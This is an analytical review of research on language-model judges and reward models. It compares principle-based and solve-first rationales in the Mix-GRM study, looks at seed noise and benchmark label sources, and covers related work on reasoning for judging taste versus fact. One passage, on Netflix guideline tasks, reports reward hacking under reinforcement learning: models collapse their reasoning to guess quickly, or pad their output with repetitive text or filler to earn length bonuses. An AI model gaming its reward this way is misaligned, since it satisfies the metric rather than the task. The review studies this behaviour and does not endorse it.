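After SFT, the breadth judge leads the depth judge by 3.4 percentage points on preference but trails it by 2.6 on correctness. Compared with the baseline, both lost more than they gained. The breadth judge gained 1.1 points on preference and lost 2.0 on correctness, while the depth judge gained 0.6 on correctness and lost 2.3 on preference. The results at this stage are better evidence that the wrong style hurts than that the right style helps.

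Even the depth judge's gain of 0.6 points is doubtful, because its published figures are inconsistent. On RewardBench 2, the depth judge scored 45.1% on factuality and 75.4% on mathematics, which average 60.3%. The summary gives 63.7%, the same as the baseline's score, so it may be a copying error. If the two subtask scores are right, the depth judge's correctness score after SFT is 72.1%, no better than the baseline's. The equivalent figures for the other judges are consistent.

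After reinforcement learning, the depth judge gained 5.1 points on preference, matching the breadth judge at 71.0%. Its lead on correctness grew to 6.2 points, and the breadth judge finished 4.9 points below the baseline on that measure. On these averages, a developer who had to choose one style for everything would have no reason to choose principles.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the structure of a rationale limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. This seems plausible, because training can only reinforce what the judge already writes some of the time. A depth rationale contains a solution and up to three principles, so a judge can learn to pick better principles for a chat question. A breadth rationale doesn't contain a solution, and if the judge almost never solves the problem, training has almost no successful solutions to reinforce.

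### Could the differences be due to chance?

Zhang and colleagues report one score for each judge, without repeated training runs or error bars. If they trained the same judge again with the examples in a different order, its scores would change somewhat, but we don't know by how much.

Other experiments give a rough idea of how much scores vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes retraining a language model with a change only to the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some starting values. The scores varied between runs by roughly twice the sampling error on a test of 1,000 questions, which was 3.4 points. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) compares two methods of training score-only reward models, with five seeds for each. The better method's lead on RewardBench averaged 1.46 points, with an error of ±0.61. If that is the standard error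 of the average, the lead in a single pair of runs would typically differ from that average by about 1.4 points.

By this standard, the gains of 0.6 and 1.1 points after SFT could easily be chance, and the losses of about 2 points are only suggestive. The gap of 6.2 points on correctness after RLVR is much harder to attribute to chance. The depth judge also beat the breadth judge on ten of the eleven correctness subtasks.

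One odd result suggests training introduced some noise. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, the baseline's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 73.8% during reinforcement learning, while the mixed judge's barely changed and the other two judges improved. The baseline's low score there accounts for about half of the breadth judge's lead over the baseline on preference after RLVR.

Another limit is that all four judges come from one 8-billion-parameter model. The benefit of solving first depends on whether the judge can solve the problem. A stronger model would solve more problems correctly, which should make the depth style more useful. But it might also solve them in an ordinary rationale without special training, which would reduce the style's advantage over the baseline.

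### Correctness by subject

The averages hide large differences between subjects. The table groups the eleven correctness subtasks and gives a simple average for each group.

| Subject | Baseline, SFT | Breadth, SFT | Depth, SFT | Baseline, RLVR | Breadth, RLVR | Depth, RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (four sets) | 77.2% | 71.5% | 80.6% | 81.4% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| Knowledge and science (two sets) | 56.1% | 56.0% | 60.8% | 59.5% | 57.4% | 61.3% |
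| Programming (three sets) | 66.9% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 69.0% | 71.5% |
| Programming in RMB, labeled by GPT-4 scores | 86.4% | 86.8% | 81.1% | 89.5% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| Factuality (one set) | 46.0% | 51.1% | 45.1% | 62.0% | 55.7% | 61.8% |

Much of the breadth judge's deficit comes from mathematics, where it trailed the depth judge by 9 points after SFT and 12 points after RLVR. Reinforcement learning raised the baseline's average in mathematics by about 4 points but did not raise the breadth judge's. On RewardBench's mathematics items, the breadth judge's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.3%.

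The depth judge's advantage over the baseline was less consistent in mathematics. After SFT, it led by 11.8 points on the competition problems in PPE and 8.9 on RewardBench, but trailed by 1.3 on RM-Bench and 6.0 on RewardBench 2. The RewardBench 2 mathematics set has only 183 items, so the 6.0-point deficit amounts to about 11 questions.

On the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, solving first raised accuracy from the baseline's 59.9% to 66.8% after SFT. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, every judge scored between 51.9% and 55.6% at both stages, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A likely explanation is that an 8-billion-parameter model can rarely solve these questions, so writing down its own answer first does little to help it judge.

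The depth style didn't help with programming after SFT. One likely reason is that two working programs can look completely different, and these judges couldn't run them. After RLVR, the depth judge moved ahead on the three sets whose labels reflect whether the code works. The fourth set, from RMB, is a poor test of correctness because its labels are GPT-4's helpfulness scores. The depth judge had its worst programming result after SFT on this set, 5.3 points below the baseline.

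Factuality was the clearest exception after SFT, when the breadth judge was 6 points ahead of the depth judge. A small model has to rely on its memory to produce its own account of the facts, and a false memory could lead it to reject the accurate answer. That may explain the depth judge's poor start, but it doesn't explain why the depth judge was ahead after RLVR, when it scored 61.8% and the breadth judge scored 55.7%.

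### What the preference group contains

If principles are the right method for judging subjective preference, the breadth judge should lead most clearly where the labels record what people liked. Only one of the seven preference subtasks consists of direct user votes. The next table shows where the labels come from.

| Preference subtask | Source of the label | Breadth, SFT | Depth, SFT | Breadth, RLVR | Depth, RLVR |
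|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | Votes on Chatbot Arena | 63.5% | 63.1% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| RewardBench, chat | Earlier ratings and human checks | 83.7% | 80.3% | 86.2% | 85.3% |
| RMB, helpfulness | GPT-4 scores | 77.9% | 70.1% | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| RewardBench 2, focus | The bad answers respond to an altered prompt | 84.5% | 72.2% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| RewardBench 2, instruction following | A program checks the answer | 33.8% | 28.1% | 28.8% | 26.3% |
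| PPE, instruction following | A program checks the answer | 55.6% | 54.1% | 55.3% | 56.4% |
| RM-Bench, chat | The bad answers contain inserted factual errors | 65.9% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 75.6% |

The two styles of rationale scored practically the same on the votes at both stages, and the votes are the experiment's most direct test of taste. This set has roughly 10,000 pairs after the researchers dropped the ties, so even a 2-point difference would probably have shown up. The baseline also scored about the same, at 64.3% and then 65.8%. Disagreement among voters limits how high any judge can score, and all the judges may be approaching that limit, which would leave little room for any style to stand out.

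Some of the other subtasks have definite right answers. Zhang and colleagues say they follow Frick and colleagues' division into preference and correctness, which puts the instruction-following part of PPE under correctness. Malik and colleagues built the focus items by having a language model rewrite each prompt slightly and answer the new version, so that the bad answers are off topic. The depth judge was 12 points behind on these items after SFT, perhaps because it wrote its own answer without checking whether the candidates had addressed the right question. Reinforcement learning eliminated the difference.

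RM-Bench's chat items are the least suited to the preference group, because Liu and colleagues kept only prompts about facts, and human annotators confirmed that each bad answer contained an error. The depth judge led by about 5 points on these items at both stages. The size of the lead is uncertain with only 129 prompts, but the result is consistent with the idea that solving the problem first helps when judging facts.

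On the first three rows, which are the closest to taste, the breadth judge still leads after RLVR, with an average of 77.1% to the depth judge's 75.6%. On the other four subtasks, the depth judge leads by 61.9% to 60.8%. These results support a weaker form of the original claim about preference. But most of the breadth judge's remaining lead comes from RMB, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, and none of it comes from the human votes. GPT-4 may have scored answers on the kinds of qualities listed in a set of principles, so a judge that uses such a list could agree with GPT-4 more often without predicting human preferences any better.

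### The wrong language and the wrong reaction

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two styles with two questions. The breadth judge got the Japanese question about Afghanistan and Pakistan right, while the depth judge got it wrong. The results were reversed on the chemistry question.

An ordinary rationale failed on both questions. On the chemistry question, the judge chose the longer answer because it covered several options, despite an instruction in the judging prompt to ignore length. Besides an instruction to be impartial, a rationale apparently needs to contain something that reveals the fault.

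The two trained styles failed in opposite ways. The depth judge's principles for the Japanese question, "comprehensive contextualization" and "balanced presentation", were about content, so they could not reveal that an answer was in the wrong language. The researchers call this "attentional tunneling". The breadth judge considered more features of the chemistry answers but had no result to check them against.

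Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their explanation, so the examples don't show how often each failure occurs. The Japanese example also involves more than taste, because most users who write in Japanese want a reply in Japanese, and a simple program could detect the mismatch. The list of principles helped because it covered more properties of the replies, and that would help with any task that has unstated requirements, whether the label came from a vote or a test.

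### More principles and better selection

The breadth judge in the main experiment was trained on lists that combine two rationales. The researchers also tried combining three and four, and report that performance rose with each addition. With four, they compared ways of choosing principles from the pool. Keeping the ten most frequent principles worked best, followed by keeping all of them and then choosing at random. The best version scored 71.8% on preference and 72.7% on correctness.

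This is hard to reconcile with the claim that principles harm correctness. In the main results after SFT, the baseline scored 72.2% on correctness, the depth judge 72.8% at most, and the breadth judge only 70.2%. If the new version's scores also come from after SFT, then a better list of principles removed the whole deficit. The new version's average across both kinds of task would then be 72.3%, higher than the mixed judge's 71.8% after SFT.

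One possible explanation is that frequency is a poor filter when there are only two rationales, because a principle can appear only in one or both. With four, recurring principles are easier to separate from accidental ones. The harm to correctness would then come from weak principles, such as those that reward length, rather than from using principles at all. The better lists require DeepSeek-V3 to write four rationales for each training example instead of two.

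But Zhang and colleagues don't say which stage of training these scores come from. If they come from after RLVR, the improved breadth judge is still 3.7 points below the baseline on correctness and 5.0 below the depth judge. It is also unclear why performance rises steadily from one rationale to four in this test when going from one to two lowered correctness at both stages in the main results. The researchers may have used a different set-up for this test or plotted a different average. The scores seem more likely to come from after SFT, because the test changes only the SFT examples, but settling the question would require repeating the experiment with the better lists at both stages.

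The quality of the training examples doesn't explain the breadth judge's weakness. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts matched the labels on 87.1% of the training pairs with ordinary rationales, 90.2% with merged lists of principles and 88.5% with solve-first rationales. A large model can apparently reach the right verdict with a list of principles because it already understands the problem, and an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't gain that understanding by copying the list.

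Removing the examples with wrong verdicts made little difference. A judge trained on 9,000 unfiltered examples scored 69.8%, and one trained on 9,000 examples with correct verdicts scored 70.1%. These scores conflict with a statement elsewhere in the paper that unfiltered examples worked better. Zhang and colleagues reasonably call the 0.3-point difference negligible, but by the same standard a 0.6-point gain for the depth style is too small to mean much.

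### Why the mixed judge did best

The mixed judge beat each single-style judge even on the tasks that were supposed to suit that judge's style. After SFT, it led the breadth judge by 0.7 points on preference and the depth judge by 0.7 on correctness. After RLVR, the leads were 1.6 and 1.0 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to matching the style to the task, and the mixed judge did use the intended style more often after RLVR, on 95% of test items, up from 73%.

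A small set of items has a large effect on the preference result. The instruction-following part of RewardBench 2 has only 160 items but counts for a tenth of the preference average. After RLVR, the mixed judge got 60 of them right, the breadth judge 46 and the depth judge 42, while guessing would get about 40. Without this set, the mixed judge's lead on preference falls from 1.6 points to 1.0 over the breadth judge and 0.6 over the depth judge.

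After RLVR, the mixed judge beat the depth judge on seven of the eleven correctness subtasks and tied on one. Its largest lead was 4 points, on factuality. It was slightly behind on both sets of knowledge and science questions, so learning to use principles on other tasks may have made it slightly worse at questions where only the answer's correctness matters.

The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from matching each style to the right task or from learning both styles. Zhang and colleagues assigned the styles by task and don't report a judge trained with the assignment randomized or reversed. If a judge trained on a random mixture scored 72% on preference and 78% on correctness, matching would matter much less than learning both styles. Reversing the assignment would most directly test the claim that the wrong style makes a judge worse.

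*RM-OPD* (2026) found that a judge trained by reinforcement learning on several subjects together consistently lagged behind specialists trained on one subject each. The proposed reason is that the subjects require conflicting changes to the model's parameters. All four judges in the Mix-GRM experiment trained on every subject and differed only in their rationales, so a specialist trained only on mathematics might still beat the mixed judge at mathematics.

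### Comparison with other judges

Zhang and colleagues report that Mix-GRM surpasses leading open judges by an average of 8.2%, which is its lead in percentage points over the average of seven rivals. It leads the best of them by 2.9 points. Both figures cover the full benchmarks, including safety.

| Judge | Training examples | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mix-GRM after RLVR | 30,000 | 79.4% |
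| Baseline after RLVR | 30,000 | 76.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-8B (score only) | 44,000 | 76.5% |
| FARE-8B | 2.5 million | 75.9% |
| Mix-GRM after SFT | 9,000 | 75.1% |
| RubricRM-8B | 36,000 | 74.7% |
| Baseline after SFT | 9,000 | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-7B | 73,000 | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 1.4 million | 65.2% |

After RLVR, the baseline with ordinary rationales was 5.7 points above the rivals' average, and the two styles added another 2.5. So most of the 8.2-point lead must come from other things, such as a newer base model, the choice of training data or the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised the mixed judge by 4.3 points and the baseline by 3.6, so the styles made it slightly more effective.

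After SFT on 9,000 examples, the mixed judge nearly matched FARE-8B, which was trained on 2.5 million. So few examples were enough partly because DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, generated the reasoning in each one.

Mix-GRM isn't the most accurate judge of its size. The comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which outputs only a score. Malik and colleagues report that it scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 92.8% on RM-Bench. Mix-GRM scored 77.5% and 82.7%. The papers may weight the subjects within each benchmark differently, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. A judge evidently doesn't need to write a good rationale to score well on these benchmarks. These gaps don't affect the comparison between the two styles, which uses the same base model throughout.

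### Choosing answers and training another model

Zhang and colleagues also tested Mix-GRM on a practical task, best-of-10 selection, in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten answers to each question and a judge picked one. Mix-GRM's choices were the most accurate on all four tests, two in mathematics and two in programming. On the hardest level of MATH, its choices were correct 43.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for RM-R1 and 35.2% for FARE-8B. That level has more than 1,300 problems, so the 5.5-point lead over RM-R1 is unlikely to be due to which problems were included.

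The procedure comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. One of the ten answers is the model's default answer, for which it always picks the most likely next token, and the other nine involve some randomness. The judge compares all 45 pairs, and the answer with the most wins is its choice. To measure how much a judge helps, Zhou and colleagues calculate

h = (accuracy with the judge − accuracy of the default answer) / (accuracy of a perfect choice − accuracy of the default answer)

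A perfect judge has h = 1, and a judge that adds nothing has h = 0. Choosing at random gave h = −0.19 across their tests, because the randomly sampled answers were worse on average than the default one. Zhang and colleagues compare Mix-GRM with random and perfect selection, but beating random selection doesn't show that a judge is worth using. On mathematics, none of the ten judges in the earlier study reliably beat a majority vote, which needs no judge. It is not known whether Mix-GRM would beat a majority vote.

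The other practical test used the judges to produce training data. GPT-4o mini wrote five answers to each of 50,000 prompts, four-fifths of which were about mathematics, and each judge picked the best and worst answer to each prompt. The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B on these picks with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answer and less likely to produce the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

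| Judge that chose the training pairs | Instruction following (win rate) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 5.3% | 45.0% |
| Mix-GRM | 12.1% | 46.4% |
| FARE-8B | 12.0% | 45.8% |
| RM-R1-7B | 11.1% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 11.1% | 45.6% |
| RubricRM-8B | 10.5% | 45.9% |

Training on any of the judges' choices roughly doubled the win rate on instruction following, and the differences between the judges were small by comparison. Mix-GRM was 14 points more accurate than DeepSeek-GRM on the benchmarks, yet the models trained on their choices differed by only 1.0 point on instruction following and 0.8 on mathematics. This may be partly because picking the best and worst of five answers is easier than separating two similar ones, and because errors in single comparisons partly cancel out over ten pairs. The DPO test omits the baseline, breadth and depth judges,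 so it doesn't show whether the style of the rationale matters for training another model.

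## Whether reasoning helps judges of taste as it helps judges of fact

Most studies of reasoning in judges compare more reasoning with less, not principles with verification. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, also called thinking, in which they write out a long train of thought before answering. Researchers can switch this mode on or off and keep everything else the same, but doing so doesn't determine whether the judge uses the extra text to solve the problem, list principles or do some of each. These studies therefore test the claim about principles and verification only indirectly. If the claim is right, reasoning should help more on tasks that a judge can check than on matters of taste.

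### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, as judges with and without reasoning on items from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming. On safety and knowledge, the gains were small and sometimes negative.

The knowledge items in JudgeBench are college-level multiple-choice questions with known answers, so this division isn't between fact and taste. It more likely depends on whether the judge can work out the answer, because thinking for longer can correct a miscalculation but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

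The researchers also describe three patterns in individual cases. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check something, such as the intermediate steps of a calculation. It made little difference when the better answer was obvious, as with simple factual recall. It did harm when it led the judge to include irrelevant considerations, much as weak principles can make a list of principles worse. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often each pattern occurs.

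*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on RewardBench and also tests other ways of helping a judge that doesn't reason, including a rubric and a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last column is a simple average of the four categories.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
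| 1.7B, plain prompt | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% | 67.6% |
| 1.7B, rubric | 87.3% | 49.7% | 84.5% | 63.4% | 71.2% |
| 1.7B, reference answer | 91.6% | 49.6% | 67.9% | 74.4% | 70.9% |
| 1.7B, thinking | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% | 77.9% |
| 4B, plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| 4B, rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% |
| 4B, reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% |
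| 4B, thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% |

Thinking raised the average by about 10 points at both model sizes, and neither the rubrics nor the reference answers eliminated that advantage. The Reasoning category (mathematics and programming) gained 19 to 21 points. The researchers write that Chat Hard consistently gained the most, but in their figures Reasoning gained more at both sizes, though only slightly more for the 4B model.

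RewardBench provides little evidence on whether reasoning helps judges of taste. Many Chat Hard items pair an answer that follows the instruction with one that only appears to, and a judge can check which is which. The ordinary chat items are closer to taste, but the 4B judge already got 95% of them right without thinking, so thinking had little room to improve its score.

Safety was the exception, since rubrics helped there more than thinking did. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and the safety rubrics describe what a proper refusal contains. Whether an answer should be a refusal depends on a policy, and a judge can't work out someone else's policy by thinking harder. The rubrics supplied that policy, but in doing so they also revealed part of the labeling standard to the judge.

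Thinking also made the 4B judge less sensitive to length. When another model padded the wrong answers with extra words, the judge kept its original verdict 83.5% of the time with thinking and 73.9% without.

Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tests judges of text and images, reports larger gains from thinking on verifiable reasoning than on open-ended tasks, and larger gains for small models than for big ones. In *OSReward* (2026), where judges decide whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer, the gain from thinking was 2.8 points for the weakest judge and 0.4 for the strongest. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports that thinking usually helped judges of legal answers too.

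### Reading the candidate's reasoning

A judge's prompt can also include the reasoning behind an answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, using judges that wrote no reasoning of their own. Each judge saw a model's answers to 500 short factual questions and had to reply "certain" if it was sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. It then judged the answers again with the answering model's full reasoning attached.

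The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted. (The paper reports these errors as a share of all answers.)

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers alone | With its reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers alone | With its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

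The weak judge accepted many more wrong answers after reading the reasoning behind them. Claude and DeepSeek found errors in the small model's reasoning and accepted fewer wrong answers. However, the share of correct answers Claude rejected also rose, from 9% to 44%. Reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, misled every judge in the table.

Part of the effect comes from how smoothly the reasoning reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the year, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers and the arguments for them had not changed. The same statements placed at the end reduced it only to 39%.

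Although these are questions of fact, more reasoning often made the verdicts worse. Nobody asked the judges to solve the questions or check each step, so this isn't evidence against verification. But it does mean a claim like "reasoning helps judges of fact" is incomplete unless we specify whose reasoning.

### Netflix's guideline checks

*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning on four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix's recommendation service. The judge decides whether a user's query breaks sensitivity guidelines, whether a generated response complies with them, whether the text of a response answers the query, and whether the recommended title answers it. The labels come from people who apply the company's internal guidelines.

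The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" items and the "no" items, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. Each cell shows the score without reasoning, then with it.

| Task | Frontier model | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.901 → 0.887 | 0.707 → 0.724 | 0.748 → 0.805 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.622 → 0.619 | 0.555 → 0.646 | 0.561 → 0.520 |
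| Quality of response text | 0.892 → 0.876 | 0.402 → 0.465 | 0.458 → 0.512 |
| Quality of recommended title | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.505 → 0.518 | 0.544 → 0.539 |

Reasoning slightly lowered the frontier model's score on three tasks and raised it on one. Each figure is an average of five runs, and single runs varied by just under 0.01, so the changes of 0.003 and 0.007 are probably noise. The clearest loss was on response sensitivity, where a majority vote of eight judgments scored 0.690 without reasoning and 0.574 with it. Mistral-7B improved on every task, while Qwen2.5-7B improved on two and got worse on two.

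Dong and colleagues think models with strong mathematical training reason in a rigid way that doesn't suit human guidelines, while Mistral, which is weaker at mathematics, reasons more flexibly. A simpler explanation is that Mistral had more room to improve, because it started with the lowest score on all four tasks. The models also differ in many ways besides their mathematical training.

These tasks are only partly matters of taste. The judge applies a written rule to one item rather than predicting which of two answers people will like. Whether a film fits a query is often close to a factual question.

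#### Reasoning that shrinks during training

Dong and colleagues then trained the two small models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts. Mistral improved on all four tasks. Qwen got worse on three, and its score on query sensitivity fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Its reasoning on that task also shrank from about 300 tokens to 170. The researchers call this reasoning collapse. In mathematics, such training tends to make reasoning longer and more accurate, but here the model could earn the reward at least as easily by guessing quickly.

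Their first two remedies failed. A bonus for length made the model produce repetitive text up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, with a score of 0.210. A penalty for writing less than 1,000 tokens produced coherent filler and a score of 0.760. The third version pays for length only when the verdict is right. If L is the number of tokens, the reward is

- 1 + 0.0002 × L for a correct verdict with L below 1,000
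- 1 for a correct verdict with L of 1,000 or more
- 0 for a wrong verdict

For example, a correct verdict after 900 tokens earns 1.18. Trained with this reward, Qwen wrote about 980 tokens and scored 0.851 on query sensitivity. On the recommended titles, where reasoning hadn't helped before training, its score rose to 0.572, above the 0.544 it had without reasoning.

This weakens the idea that reasoning is wrong for subjective tasks in general, since the same model did worse or better depending on how its developers rewarded the reasoning. But the published scores don't include a model trained to answer without reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the training alone. The size of the collapse is also puzzling, because the researchers kept the version that scored best on validation data, and a version from early in training should have scored close to the original 0.805.

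### Judges of creative writing

Creative writing is a better test of taste. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, including poems, stories, speeches and advertisements. They removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, as well as pairs that differed greatly in length. Trained annotators then scored the remaining texts for creativity and style, and a pair counted only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text.

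Two other benchmarks use only stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses upvotes to label 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, balanced so that longer stories don't win more often. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, in which a judge picks the best of four stories. Its labels come mostly from rankings that language models produced and people then checked, so they may favor judges that are language models.

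| Benchmark (chance) | Score-only models | Language models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench (50%) | 52.7% on average | 64.6% on average for trained reasoning judges, 53.9% for prompted models |
| StoryRMB (25%) | 15% to 50% for general models, 75.0% for the best one trained on stories | 66.3% for the best prompted model |
| LitBench (50%) | 78% for the best one trained on stories | 78% trained without reasoning, 72% trained with it, 73% for the best prompted model |

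Ying and colleagues conclude that judging taste may require explicit reasoning. They compare an average of 52.7% for score-only models with 81.8% for reasoning judges, but 81.8% is the English score of the best of three reasoning judges, all versions of RM-R1. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5% in English, while the best score-only model reached 62.6%. The three reasoning judges average 64.6% over both languages.

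The score-only side of the comparison has problems too. One of its four models, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, and its English results are nearly identical to another model's in every genre, which suggests a copying error.

Among prompted models, reasoning gave no visible advantage. OpenAI's o3, at high reasoning effort, scored 48.1% in English, and Claude 4 Opus scored 61.0% with thinking. Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't use extended reasoning, scored 68.7%. These models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

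Training on the kind of text being judged seems to matter more than whether a judge writes out its reasoning before scoring. On StoryRMB, general-purpose score-only models did badly, but an 8-billion-parameter score-only model that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories beat every prompted model they tested. WritingPreferenceBench didn't test a score-only model trained on creative writing, so its results can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training.

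The clearest evidence that reasoning can hurt a judge of taste comes from LitBench. Fein and colleagues used the same 43,827 pairs to train some judges to output only A or B and others to write a rationale first. Writing rationales lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%, although larger models recovered some of the loss.

But the rationales came from GPT-4.1, and leading prompted models agreed with the Reddit votes only about 70% of the time. The trained judge may have learned GPT-4.1's taste along with its reasoning. The training loss also covers every token of the example, so when the judge is trained to write hundreds of words of explanation, the single letter that gives its verdict contributes relatively little to the loss.

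A rationale may work better if the judge first writes criteria suited to the particular writing request, as the judge in *UniCreative* (2026) does. That judge agreed with people 80.7% of the time on what appears to be the same benchmark, compared with about 78% for the best score-only models. This is weak support for using principles on matters of taste, because the lead is under 3 points and the systems come from different teams.

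#### One model whose results run the other way

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. On 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, each judged in both orders, thinking raised the model's average accuracy from 61.1% to 63.8%. On a task with known answers, where the model had to decide whether the conclusion of a long solution was correct, thinking lowered accuracy in three of four set-ups, and the average fell from 63.5% to 58.9%.

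A gain on creative writing and a loss on correctness are the opposite of what the claim about fact and taste would predict. The gain is small enough to be chance, but the loss is harder to explain that way. Some of the loss may come from missing verdicts, which the benchmark counts as errors, because long inputs sometimes exceed what a judge can read.

The same benchmark tests principles more directly by giving judges a rubric for each task. Averaged over seven models, one of them in two modes, rubrics raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%. On creative writing, accuracy barely changed, from 57.7% to 57.8%. A reference answer raised accuracy on the correctness task from 54.9% to 81.7%. Rubrics therefore helped a lot when the annotators had judged by explicit criteria such as coverage and depth, but they didn't capture what made one story better than another.

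The results for images were similar to those for creative writing. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) compares models' scores for the creativity of pictures with people's ratings. Reasoning made no meaningful difference to the correlation overall, but lowered it by about 0.07 for one model, Qwen 3.6 Plus.

### What could reconcile the findings

Noisy labels would make any benefit of reasoning look smaller on taste. Suppose that the average majority on each pair is m, that each label is one person's vote, and that the judge picks the majority's favorite on a share a of the pairs, regardless of how large the majority is. Its accuracy is then

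a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

and a change in a changes the accuracy by only 2m − 1 times as much. If the average majority is 70%, a judge that improves from 80% to 90% at finding the favorite rises from 62% to 66% on the benchmark. A real gain of 10 points looks like 4.

Noisy labels can shrink a gain but can't turn it into a loss, so the 6-point drop on LitBench means that the rationales moved the judge away from what readers liked. Label noise is also a weak explanation for the results on WritingPreferenceBench, which includes only pairs on which most annotators agreed.

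Differences between models explain some of the rest. Weak judges often gain more from reasoning than strong ones, as Mistral did at Netflix, perhaps because a strong model already works out part of the judgment before it writes anything. But differences between models can't explain why the same Qwen3 judges gained in mathematics but not in safety, or why Qwen2.5-7B improved on one sensitivity task and got worse on the other.

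The kind of reasoning probably also matters. Dong and colleagues had the frontier model reason as each of 1,500 personas on one of the sensitivity tasks. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best, so the point of view it reasoned from greatly affected its verdicts. The best score partly reflects luck because it was picked from 1,500 attempts. The researchers haven't yet trained a judge to choose a persona for each question.

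In mathematics, a correct derivation leads to the labeled answer, but a judge of stories can argue just as carefully about structure and theme and still miss that readers preferred the other story for its joke. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their story pairs and found that the winners often had a surprising twist or clever humor. Prompted judges were noticeably more accurate when their explanations discussed the plot, while most other features of the explanations had little relation to accuracy.

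A direct test would hold the amount of reasoning constant and change only its content. The Mix-GRM experiment comes closest, and its two styles of judge scored almost the same on users' votes.

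## Choosing the method for each task

A judge that handles every kind of question needs a way to choose between principles and verification. Developers can specify the method in the prompt, train the judge to choose, or use a separate program called a router.

### An instruction in the prompt

RM-R1, the judge that Chen and colleagues trained, is prompted to choose its method by first labeling the task "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning covers mathematics, programming, and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open-ended and factual conversation, changes of style, safety questions, and general requests for help.

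When a task is labeled "reasoning", the judge solves the problem, writes down its answer, and evaluates the candidates against that answer. When a task is labeled "chat", the judge writes a rubric for the question, weights each item, justifies its choices, and compares the candidates on the rubric.

Chen and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and used RewardBench scores to see what each part contributed.

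| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| With a rubric for every task | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| With task labels | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| Full RM-R1, with SFT first | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

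Reinforcement learning alone supplied 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Writing a rubric for every task did not improve the Reasoning score, but the labels raised it from 94.2% to 96.3%, a gain of about 30 of its 1,431 items if all count equally. The Chat score fell from 93.0% to 92.3%, a difference of only two or three of 358 items, which could easily be chance.

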